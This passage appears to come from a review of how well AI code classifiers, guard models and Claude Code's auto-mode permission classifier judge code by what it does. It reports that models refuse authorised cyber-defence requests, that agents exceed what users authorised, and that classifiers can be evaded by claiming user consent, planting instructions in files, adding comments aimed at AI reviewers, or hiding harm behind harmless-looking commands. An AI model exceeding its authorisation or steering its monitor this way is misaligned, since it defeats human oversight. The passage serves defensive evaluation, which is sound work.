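Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, applied attribution to three small fine-tuned detectors. They added up the scores of the tokens in each line and rescaled the totals, so that every line $l$ had a relevance $r_l$ between 0 and 1. They set $g_l$ to 1 for lines marked as flawed and 0 for the rest, and defined *detection alignment* as

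$$\text{DA} = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

A detector that relied entirely on the flawed lines would score 1. The researchers trained each detector on three datasets in turn and tested it on BigVul, a collection of real C and C++ functions. No detector scored above 0.14 with any attribution method. Even CodeT5, which had an F1 score of 0.93 after training on BigVul, scored between 0.08 and 0.12.

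These low numbers include a 0 for each function that a detector missed. But an F1 score of 0.93 implies a recall of at least 87%, so misses can't explain CodeT5's result. Cut-off inputs might explain more of it. The detectors could read only 510 tokens of code, and 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions were longer, so some flawed lines may have been missing from the input.

The measure also penalises relevance spread thinly over many lines. Suppose a 20-line function has one flawed line with relevance 1 and 19 others with relevance 0.2 each. The flawed line is five times as relevant as any other, yet alignment is only $1/(1 + 3.8) \approx 0.21$. Some of the other lines may also be legitimate evidence. For example, a reviewer has to know a buffer's size to judge whether a line overfills it.

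Individual examples are therefore more informative than the averages. In one function, a detector gave the flawed call to `strcpy`, which copies text, a relevance of 0.35. It gave higher scores to several harmless lines, including a call to `memcpy`. Pintore and colleagues note that `memcpy` appeared in 766 of the vulnerable functions in the detector's training data and `strcpy` in only 36. This suggests that the detector had learned to associate `memcpy` with flaws, although the counts would need comparing with those for safe functions.

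### Heads that respond to safe-looking code

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce its vulnerability verdicts. They gave Gemma-2-2b, a small general-purpose model from Google, 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from PrimeVul. Among the functions the model classified correctly, they compared how sharply each attention head focused on particular tokens in the vulnerable functions and in the safe ones.

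The five heads with the largest differences all focused more sharply in safe code. Al Atiiq and colleagues call them "safety detectors" and propose that they recognise protective patterns such as bounds checks. On this account, the model labels a function "vulnerable" by default and "safe" only when these heads respond. If so, a check that never runs, like the one in Netatalk, could push the model towards "safe" as much as a working one.

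To test which parts mattered, they removed components and reran functions that the model had originally judged correctly:

| Component removed | Vulnerable functions still flagged | Safe functions still cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
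| One "safety detector" head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

These results fit poorly with the idea that the model's default verdict is "vulnerable". If that were the default, removing a head that signals safety should make the model flag more safe code. But removing the head in layer 0 made the model clear 38.5% of the vulnerable functions it had flagged and flag only 4.9% of the safe ones. The other removals also mostly pushed verdicts towards "safe". Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers themselves suggest that the default is neutral or safe and that layer 11 actively signals a flaw.

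The test used only functions that Gemma had judged correctly, so any disturbance could only lower the scores. The percentages imply that there were about 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those were all the functions Gemma had judged correctly, it had found only 35% of the vulnerable ones and cleared 94% of the safe ones, so it already leaned heavily towards "safe". The results include no comparison with 20 random neurons, which would show how much of the damage was specific to the chosen ones.

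Function length could explain the original pattern in the attention heads. In a longer function, attention is spread over more tokens, so its peaks tend to be lower. Al Atiiq and colleagues balanced the number of vulnerable and safe functions but don't describe matching them by length. If the vulnerable functions were longer, the heads would appear more focused in safe code even if they did not respond to safety at all.

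The researchers acknowledge that other models may work differently, and a model with 2 billion parameters is a poor guide to the much larger ones that companies now use for code review. The study also did not include a control in which variables were renamed. A head that detects a bounds check should respond the same way when the variables have new names, and stop responding when the check is removed.

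## What has been seen in deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used short programs that researchers had chosen and edited. Classifiers in real use have to handle whole projects, impatient users and authors trying to get past them. They are also part of larger products, in which fixed rules run before the model and a person or a second attempt follows it. Field evidence shows how classifiers perform under these conditions.

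Evidence from deployed systems has gaps that experiments don't. Companies rarely run the same work twice with one thing changed, so a difference between two groups of users or files can have many causes. A company can review the actions its classifier blocked, but it may never learn about a harmful action that the classifier allowed, so false alarms are easier to count than misses. Companies also choose what to publish, so many failures probably go unreported.

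### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and they approved 93% of these requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a model makes most of these decisions.

Fixed rules deal with the simplest actions. The agent can read and search files without a check, and it can edit files inside the project folder, where version control lets the user review the changes. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it, and it has two stages:

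1. The model outputs a single token that blocks or allows the action. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs.
2. If the first stage blocks the action, the model reads the same input again, reasons in writing and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which contain the exact commands and the contents of any files the agent writes. Anthropic removes everything the agent says about its actions, because the agent could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by stating that the user had already agreed. It also removes tool results, because web pages and files can contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. When Anthropic put both kinds of text back, the classifier did worse on a test set of unauthorised actions. When the user's messages were removed too, the classifier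 missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

This works like deleting comments before review, but it covers only the agent's commentary. Anthropic doesn't mention removing comments or changing names in scripts the agent writes, so the classifier presumably still sees them. Anthropic also acknowledges that if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

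### Error rates and the one-token stage

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on two sets of dangerous actions. One set contained 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The other contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
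|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It corresponds to about 9 of the 52 cases, so the true rate could be between roughly 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set leaves out cases nobody noticed.

By the published rates, auto mode's first stage causes fewer than half of the misses. In the other cases, it flagged a dangerous action and the reasoning stage then allowed it. Nothing re-examines the actions the first stage allows, and it might miss fewer dangerous ones if it reasoned before answering. It gives a one-token verdict, and Qwen3-235B was less accurate on SCRBench when it answered directly than when it reasoned step by step. Applying that result to auto mode is only an inference, because Anthropic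 hasn't published results for a version that reasons about every action.

The reasoning stage can still discriminate better, because the two stages have different thresholds. By the formulas of signal detection theory, adding the second stage raises discrimination (*d′*) from about 2.9 to 3.6 and the threshold for flagging an action (*c*) from −0.07 to 0.85. On the artificial data leaks, *d′* rises from about 3.5 to 4.2. Reasoning therefore seems to separate dangerous actions from harmless ones better, as the SCRBench results suggest, but Anthropic uses the improvement to interrupt users less often. These figures are rough, since the harmless and dangerous actions came from different collections.

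In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier understood the code well enough to recognise the danger, such as a command that overwrites a project's shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy up a proposed change, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

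### From option to default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Scripted runs and the configuration for US health data still started in manual mode.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for making auto mode the default. In the main experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had refused. Testers also became less careful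 over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is good evidence that people stop reading permission requests, but weaker evidence of how well they can judge a command they do read. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The comparison also included only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones each would have blocked.

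Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, the rate there would be lower even if auto mode had prevented no harm.

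In a third test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The main improvement was giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now also gets a list of the files that have changed. These facts come from the system, so the agent can't alter them by describing its actions differently.

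Anthropic says the classifier still has several drawbacks. It uses a small number of extra tokens for each action, although subscribers on the plans that changed in August no longer pay for them. When it wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually has to try again, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

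### The same command with different code behind it

Anthropic instructs auto mode's classifier to judge an action by its real effects rather than by how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can read the script in the earlier tool call. But if the script was already in the project, the classifier doesn't receive the script's contents, even if the agent has just read them, because Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input.

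In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such cases with 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run one of the project's own tools, and the tool also destroys a file it should leave alone. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. This is the reverse of a metamorphic test, since the visible text stays the same while the behaviour changes.

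| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | none |
| Claude Code auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, from OpenAI | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, from Alibaba | 67.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, given the whole dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |

The first three approvers allowed most of the harmful commands. GPT-5.6 Luna blocked most of them, but only by blocking most of the harmless commands too. Another guard, TS-Guard, blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless command in 8.8% of their harmless twins.

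If a classifier sees a command but not the code that the command runs, that code can't affect its output, just as comments can't affect it once they are deleted. A better model can't solve this problem without more information.

The exact rates for auto mode are less certain. Wu and colleagues used the official Claude Code program, but with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. The run without an approver used different software around the agent, so the gap between 71.6% and 62.7% may not be due to the classifier alone. The test was also hard for auto mode because Anthropic tuned it to catch agents that exceed their instructions, and here the user had asked for the command that did the damage.

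On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, auto mode did somewhat better. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks, compared with 19.7% without an approver. Many SABER tasks involve dangers visible in the command or the conversation, such as an instruction planted in a file the agent reads.

### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

A general-purpose model also acts as a safety classifier when it decides whether to help with a request. Campbell, Kale and colleagues studied this in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), using requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The students sent 2,390 requests to three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. All the students had permission to do the work, but the models refused 12.2% of their requests.

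Requests that contained any of eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as semantically equivalent and conclude that vocabulary drives refusals.

However, the researchers sorted the requests by keyword and compared the totals without matching the groups, so the groups could differ in other ways. Their tasks probably differed, because people are more likely to write "exploit" when they ask about attacks than when they ask about log files. Refusal rates by task ranged from zero for log analysis to 43.8% for making systems more secure, with malware analysis at 34.3%. The researchers' rules also used the word "exploit" to assign requests to one of the task categories. The overall rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any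 of the eleven words.

The method of counting refusals may have widened the gap. Software searched each reply for phrases typical of a refusal, including "potentially malicious", which could also appear in a helpful answer about malware. In a check of 200 replies, the software counted half as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. Based on the published agreement rate, about a third of the flagged replies were not refusals. If such mistakes were more common in answers about attacks, they would have inflated the 30.5% figure.

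A better test would be to rewrite each request without the suspicious word. The paper's appendix attempts this, but its instructions tell a model to keep the attack vocabulary and remove statements of authorisation, such as membership of the defending team. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7% after this change, which suggests that claiming permission made refusals more likely, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. But the paper describes the rewritten requests as ones that the models had refused. If the researchers reran only those, some would have succeeded on a second attempt even without rewriting.

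Campbell and colleagues also found that a numerical summary of a request's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than keywords and authorisation did, with an AUROC of 0.827 against 0.572. They conclude that the models don't simply match keywords. This is plausible, but the low score for keywords is weak evidence for this, because words that appear in 5% of requests can't explain most refusals, however strongly the models react to them.

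### Text addressed to AI reviewers

In March 2026, the internet company Cloudflare found customers' scripts containing statements to AI reviewers that the code was harmless. This shows that people outside research labs do try to influence classifiers with text that does not affect what the code does. Cloudflare (2026) then tested how well this works by adding similar text to 100 scripts that its systems had already identified as malicious or abusive and giving them to seven models.

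With a moderate amount of added text, the three most capable models caught as many scripts as they did without it, or slightly more. Of the four cheaper, faster models, one caught far fewer, one caught slightly fewer, and two caught more. The model with the largest drop had been the best of the seven on the unaltered scripts, so accuracy on ordinary files again did not predict stability. With heavy repetition, five of the seven models flagged more scripts than they had originally, the opposite of the intended effect. Some models' verdicts also changed with the language of the added text, although the code was the same.

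File size mattered more than the wording. The models caught almost all of the small scripts and missed most of the largest ones, with or without the added text. The size comparison is less controlled, because Cloudflare added the text itself but took the file sizes as it found them, and large scripts may differ from small ones in other ways. Cloudflare also had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit the models' input limits, which may have removed the harmful code from some of them.

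Cloudflare reports no results for harmless scripts. A model that flags more malicious files after heavy repetition may flag any file containing such text, including those of an honest developer who writes notes for AI tools. Cloudflare's existing rules had already caught all 100 scripts, and scripts that evade those rules may be harder for the models too.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before review, replacing variable names with neutral ones, and asking about a specific kind of abuse instead of abuse in general. It did not publish a test of these measures. Replacing names could make a classifier less accurate if it isn't used to the new ones, as happened with one of the package scanners that Guo and colleagues tested on scrambled code.

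### Guard models and insecure code

Guard models have a wider job than vulnerability detectors, and older ones were poor at recognising insecure code. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 of them, including products from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. When the guards saw both a request and a model's reply, their median recall on insecure code was 14%, and six of them caught nothing. Only three caught more than half, and they also raised many false alarms:

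| Guard model | Insecure examples flagged | Safe examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 71.1% | 60.0% |
| LlamaGuard 3 1B (Meta) | 58.0% | 65.1% |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 56.4% | 28.3% |
| Granite Guardian 5B (IBM) | 35.7% | 2.7% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B (Meta) | 2.7% | 0.0% |

Many of the same guards did well on conversations about malware. LlamaGuard 3 8B, for example, detected 73.7% of them. A request for malware usually contains words that reveal its purpose, while insecure code can look like any other code. Giving the guards the reply as well as the request raised average recall on insecure code only from 15% to 19%, so the reply apparently added little useful information.

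These results don't prove that the guards couldn't understand the code. Many guards apply a fixed list of forbidden topics, and a guard with no rule about insecure code may be following its policy when it lets such code through. Kang and colleagues also used language models to write the examples, which may differ from real conversations.

General-purpose models did better when asked directly about security. In *Broken by Default* (2026), five of them reviewed AI-written code and found 70 of 89 flaws (78.7%). This is only a loose comparison because the test was different and the figure comes without a false alarm rate.

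More recent tests of guards mostly cover agents' actions rather than insecure code. On runs of Claude Code, *HazardAuditor* (2026) reports an accuracy of 58.5% for LlamaGuard 3 8B, 61.5% for Qwen3Guard and 75.0% for GPT-5.2. BraveGuard, which was built on Qwen3Guard for use with agents, reached 81.5%. In a second set of tests, Qwen3Guard caught 1% to 4% of the harmful runs, while BraveGuard caught 80% to 92%. The two guards are about the same size, so Qwen3Guard's failures seem to come largely from its training and policy.

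## What it takes to base a verdict on execution

When a guard model reads code and returns a verdict, people can check the verdict only by reading the code again. A *grounded verdict* is based on program analysis, an observed run or a proof, so people can check it even if they trust neither the program's author nor the model.

The available methods differ in how much work they take and in what they guarantee. The easiest only cleans up the text before a model reads it, while the hardest proves something about every possible run of the code.

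### Printing the code in a standard form

*Normalisation* puts each program into a standard form before the classifier receives it, for example by deleting comments and provably dead code and numbering the local variables. Versions one to four of the database function then all come out like this:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    v1 = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(v1).fetchall()
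```

Version five comes out differently, because the repair changed code that runs.

A classifier that receives only this text can't respond to the differences between the first four versions. But normalisation doesn't help it recognise the injection, so it may wrongly clear all four.

The normaliser can safely drop the extra function in version four only if nothing outside the file calls it. Another file might import the function, and a Python program can look up a function by name at run time. The normaliser therefore needs the whole program, or a list of the functions that code outside the file can call. Even an uncalled function can have an effect, because Python calculates the default values of its parameters when it runs the definition.

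The standard form also loses useful information, such as a true comment about a check in another file, or names that indicate what a program is for. Thornton tested the effect of removing comments on a vulnerability detector, but the results were too noisy to show how much the loss hurts detection. A system can limit the loss by keeping comments separate from the code and treating them as claims to verify, as in Liu and Gao's two-step check.

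### Preparing large packages for a model

Scanners for malicious packages have a more basic problem, which is that many files are too long for a model to read. Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026), in *CASHEWS*, describe a tool that prepares files from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It works in four stages:

1. It decodes scrambled text, repeating the process until nothing more changes or it reaches a limit.
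2. It separates bundled libraries and embedded code into units.
3. It looks for sensitive operations, such as running a command or sending data over a network, and keeps the statements that might affect them.
4. It shortens long names and long pieces of text.

The tool also removes the author's comments, so any comment that the model receives is a marker that the tool itself added.

The researchers tested three models, each with a single prompt and with a three-stage procedure. Their main test used 512 files of more than 25,000 tokens, 166 of them malicious. They counted a file as cleared if the scanner couldn't read it. If a prepared file was still too long, the scanner read only its three most suspicious units. They also report results for their full set of 4,884 files, half of them malicious.

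| Scanner | Malicious files missed, large files only | Malicious files missed, all files |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, one prompt | 36.7% → 21.1% | 7.2% → 6.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one prompt | 34.9% → 19.3% | 7.3% → 8.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, one prompt | 34.3% → 15.7% | 11.5% → 10.8% |
| GPT-5 nano, three stages | 30.1% → 16.3% | 10.5% → 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, three stages | 28.3% → 20.5% | 9.5% → 13.1% |
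| DeepSeek V4 Flash, three stages | 40.4% → 22.3% | 10.6% → 10.0% |

On large files, every scanner missed far fewer malicious files, and false alarms rose by less than two percentage points. Most of the improvement seems to come from reading files that had been too long. Before the fallback to three units, preparation cut the misses of the three single-prompt scanners by about 46 in total. But when Noirot Ferrand and colleagues compared verdicts on the same inputs before and after preparation, apparently using only those the models could read in both forms, they found that preparation had corrected 27 misses and caused 18 new ones.

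On smaller files, preparation sometimes made results worse. The three-stage Luna scanner missed about 100 more malicious files under 25,000 tokens. The researchers conclude that the tool is mainly suited to large files. The tool may have removed clues that the models were using, though they didn't test this.

CASHEWS replaces only names above a certain length, so it doesn't produce a full standard form. It also skips the third stage for about 73% of the large files, often because they are too complex to analyse safely. This caution makes the output less uniform but reduces the risk of deleting the malicious code. Preparation took a median of 30 seconds per large file and lowered the net cost of scanning by about a third.

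### Finding dead code without proof

Ordinary programming tools find only the simplest unreachable code, meaning code that can never run. In *DCE-LLM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 62 kinds of unreachable code and found that IntelliJ IDEA, a popular Java editor, recognised 18. They then trained a small model to pick out suspicious lines and a larger one to judge and explain them. Their system had an F1 score of 96.7% for unreachable code and 94.0% for unused code, compared with 64.0% and 41.0% for GPT-4o.

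The researchers kept 30 of the 62 kinds out of the training data, so the first score doesn't only reflect memorization. The second score is less informative because existing tools supplied the labels for unused code, so a high score mostly means that the system agrees with those tools.

When DCE-LLM labelled a program as containing unreachable code, it was wrong about one time in 40. A normaliser that acted on such labels would sometimes delete code that runs, which could include the check that makes a function safe or the line that makes it dangerous. A safer design would use the model to suggest dead code, and delete that code only if a solver proved it can never run.

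### Following data through a program

Program analysis can produce a verdict without having a language model interpret the text. One widely used method is *taint tracking*, a form of data-flow analysis. The user marks certain values as untrusted and certain operations as dangerous, and the tool looks for ways an untrusted value could reach a dangerous operation. For the database function, the untrusted value is `name` and the dangerous operation is passing a command to `execute`.

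In version one, `name` flows into `query` and then into the command, so the tool gives a warning. The comment in version two isn't part of any route. Version three has the same route with a different label. Version four has an extra function, but `name` never reaches it. In version five, `name` goes to `execute` separately from the command, so there is no warning. The tool needs only two simple rules to get all five versions right.

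Somebody who knows the libraries has to supply these rules. If no rule identifies a function as sending commands to a database, the tool will miss injections through it. The tool also has to recognise checks. If the comment in version two is true and another function rejects every name that contains a quotation mark, a tool that doesn't recognise this check will still warn about the program as a whole.

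A warning's meaning depends on which runs the analysis covers. An analysis *over-approximates* if it covers everything the program can do and some things it can't. It *under-approximates* if it covers only things the program can do, but not all of them.

| Analysis | If it reports a flaw | If it reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximates | The flaw may be impossible in practice | The program doesn't have the flaw |
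| Under-approximates | The flaw is real | The program may still have the flaw |
| Does some of each | The flaw may be impossible in practice | The program may still have the flaw |

Most practical tools belong in the last row. They treat every branch as reachable, which causes false alarms, and skip code they can't analyze, which causes misses.

Developers who receive too many false alarms stop reading the warnings. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) had three language models sort real warnings from false ones in four hand-labelled datasets the models had not seen before. The best model's F1 score ranged from 0.52 to 0.96, depending on the dataset. Having models debate, or answer several times and choose the most consistent answer, usually did not help.

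Using a language model this way can also undo the benefit of the analysis. If a sound tool reports a possible injection and the model dismisses it, the final verdict again depends on how the model reads the text. The dismissal needs its own evidence, such as the line containing the check and an analysis showing that the program can't bypass it.

### Running a program on symbols

*Symbolic execution* runs a program with a symbol in place of each input. In version one, the name becomes a symbol $N$, and the command becomes fixed text with $N$ in the middle. A solver, a program that searches for values that meet given conditions, then looks for an $N$ that changes the structure of the command and finds one that contains a quotation mark. In version five, the command doesn't contain $N$, so no name can change it.

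When a program reaches a branch that depends on the input, the tool follows both sides and records the condition for each. The work grows quickly, because a function with 30 independent branches in a row has $2^{30}$ paths, about a billion, and a loop may add paths without limit. If the tool covers every path and the solver resolves every condition, the result is exact for the tool's model of the programming language and libraries. Usually the tool reaches a time limit first and has checked only some of the paths.

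Rice's theorem implies that no tool can correctly decide what every program does, so a reliable tool must sometimes return "unknown". A company that uses one must choose whether to block unknown code, send it to a person or fall back on a language model. If it chooses the model, it should record which verdicts came from analysis and which came from the model, because only the verdicts from analysis are grounded in what the code does.

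### Running the real program

Testers can also run the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with copies of the files and databases it needs, and record what it does. To test the database function, they could create a user called O'Reilly and look him up. Versions one to four stop with an error, while version five returns O'Reilly's record.

The name and the recorded error form a witness that anyone can check by repeating the run, and no ordinary comment can change the result. The same method would help with the project tools that Wu and colleagues used to test auto mode, where harmful and harmless tools ran under identical commands. In a sandbox, the harmful tool would delete a file and the harmless one would not, but the approver would still need to know which files the tool is supposed to delete.

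A witness proves only the behavior that occurs when it runs. The error shows that part of the name reached the database as SQL, but not that an outsider can reach the function or read other people's data. If a language model wrote the test, somebody should also rerun it in a fresh sandbox, because the model may have changed the program or the environment to make the test succeed.

A *fuzzer* searches for witnesses automatically by running a program on many generated inputs. Suppose it makes eight-character names at random from the 95 printable characters in ASCII, a standard character set. About 8% of the names contain an apostrophe, so 100 attempts would almost certainly expose the flaw in version one.

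Random inputs are much less useful against a function that misbehaves for only one eight-character name. There are about 6.6 quadrillion such names, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 210 years. Many fuzzers improve their chances by keeping inputs that reach new code and altering them further. Symbolic execution may find the name immediately if the code compares it with fixed text, because the solver can take the required value from the comparison.

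A clean run doesn't prove that a program is safe. If 3,000 random names cause no errors, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of names generated the same way would cause one, but that limit doesn't apply to names chosen by an attacker. Harmful behaviour may also depend on the date, the machine or a reply from a remote server, which the sandbox may not reproduce.

Many programs are also difficult to run. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes a system that ran source files in sandboxes to collect training data for language models. It ran each file three times with identical random seeds and discarded about 75% of the files because their execution records were empty or inconsistent. A safety reviewer cannot discard such files, because each one needs a verdict.

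### Proving a property for every input

A *machine-checked proof* can cover every input without running the program on any of them. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. Readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, only the checker, the formal description of the programming language and database, and the choice of statement to prove.

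One possible statement is that a function is equivalent to a trusted version. If a company trusts version five, nobody can prove that the other four are equivalent to it, because O'Reilly is a counterexample. But if the company trusts version one because it has used it for years, a prover could show that versions two to four are equivalent to it. The check would then certify three vulnerable functions and reject version five, the only safe one.

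Another option is to prove a safety property directly. For example, the property could be that the database receives the same command whatever the name is:

$$\text{command}(m) = \text{command}(n) \quad \text{for all names } m \text{ and } n$$

Only version five has this property, because its command is fixed text. But a function that inserts the name into the command after correctly neutralising every quotation mark would also lack it. A more precise property is that the name can't change the grammatical structure of the command. That function would have this property, but proving it would require a formal description of the database's version of SQL.

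Neither property covers whether the person making the request has permission to look up that user. Somebody has to decide which properties matter, and the proof checker can't verify that the list is complete.

A proof can also cover a transformation instead of a single program. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) cites a proof that one method of scrambling a program's control flow preserves its behaviour. The proof was done in CompCert, a formally verified C compiler. A researcher who uses that method to test a classifier therefore doesn't need test suites to show that the edited program behaves like the original.

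AI has made machine-checked proofs much easier to write in 2026, since a model can make many attempts and the checker rejects those that fail. This makes proof more practical for ordinary software, but people still have to judge which statement is the right one to prove.

### Predicting a run instead of performing it

A language model can predict a program's output without running it in a sandbox, but it hasn't observed that output. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested such predictions on short Python functions from CRUXEval, a public set of output-prediction problems. They changed the inputs in one experiment and the code in another. The code changes included swapping branches, converting loops, inserting dead code and replacing names with common but irrelevant ones.

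| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original functions and inputs | 99% | 99% |
| New inputs | 79.6% | 99.4% |
| Functions with every new input right | 56.1% | 97.2% |
| Code restructured or padded | about 76% | 95.8% |
| Variables renamed | about 76% | 98.4% |

Gemini's results show that a language model can be nearly unaffected by these changes. GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on the original set did not predict how much its score would drop. Memorization may explain part of the gap, because the original problems have been public for years. Each model also ran on its default settings, so GPT-5.2 may have done little or no reasoning before it answered. The smaller GPT-5 nano scored 96.6% on the new inputs.

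All three models had more trouble with inputs that made a function crash. GPT-5.2 identified the error in 14.8% of these cases, Gemini in 48.6% and GPT-5 nano in 72.0%. The prompt asked for a return value, which may have discouraged the models from answering that the function would crash. This is still a serious weakness for a security reviewer, because a crash is often the first sign of a flaw, as with the database function, whose witness is an error.

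### Training models on execution

Developers have tried to improve such predictions by training models on records of programs running. *CWM* (2025) describes Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, whose training data included runs of more than 120 million Python functions. Each record shows which line ran and how the local variables changed. The finished model scored 94.3% on CRUXEval's original output-prediction problems.

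These records leave out global variables and external side effects, such as deleting a file or sending data over a network. A model trained on them might learn to follow a calculation without learning much about the effects that make code dangerous. Meta also trained the model on three million records of coding agents at work, which include output from real command lines and may teach the model about some of these effects.

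Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CODERL+*, use execution differently. In ordinary reinforcement learning for code, a model writes programs and receives a reward of 1 for each program that passes all its tests and 0 for each one that fails. CodeRL+ gives the model a second task based on its failures. It runs each failed program, records the last value of every variable, and asks the model to predict those values. The reward is

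$$R = \frac{\text{number of variables predicted correctly}}{\text{number of variables}}$$

A model that gets four out of five variables right scores 0.8, so it learns something from a program on which it would otherwise have scored zero.

On a test of output prediction, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 60.8% before this training, 66.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 85.0% after CodeRL+. CodeRL+ helped Llama 3.1 8B much less. That model scored 40.7% before training, 26.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 40.9% after CodeRL+. Jiang and colleagues also found that probes predicted variables' values from Qwen's hidden states more accurately after CodeRL+, although this doesn't show that the model uses those values.

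Better output prediction doesn't necessarily make a model less sensitive to inert text. Most programs in the training data have accurate variable names, so a model can learn to predict a variable's value partly from its name. Thimmaiah and colleagues point out that researchers who train models on execution tend to assume the models learn a language's rules from examples of programs running. No published study seems to have tested this assumption by comparing flip rates on edited code between models that differ only in whether they were trained on execution. Spiess and colleagues did not include Code World Model in their tests.

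A more direct approach is to train on different versions of the same program. *SemRep* (2026) trains a model on behaviour-preserving rewrites and reports that the model is less affected by them than a leading alternative. However, the test programs consisted mainly of calls to PyTorch, a machine-learning library, so they contained little to rewrite. The benefit may also not extend to new kinds of edit, since Risse and Böhme's detectors learned to handle only the kinds in their training data.

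### Coding agents in rewritten projects

Coding agents can search a project, run its code and correct their mistakes, so they have more ways to recover from confusing text than a classifier that reads a file once. Researchers have tested whether this makes agents more robust by rewriting whole projects without changing what the code does, then asking agents to fix the same bugs.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest declines. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in public Python projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files, functions and classes throughout each project, reordered definitions, and rewrote code near the bug.

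| Model | Bugs fixed, original | Bugs fixed, renaming only | Bugs fixed, all changes | Average actions per bug, original → all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 51 → 92 |

Renaming caused most of the decline. Gemini's decline was the largest, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 bugs with the strongest evidence that models had seen them in training, so its result isn't typical of the whole set.

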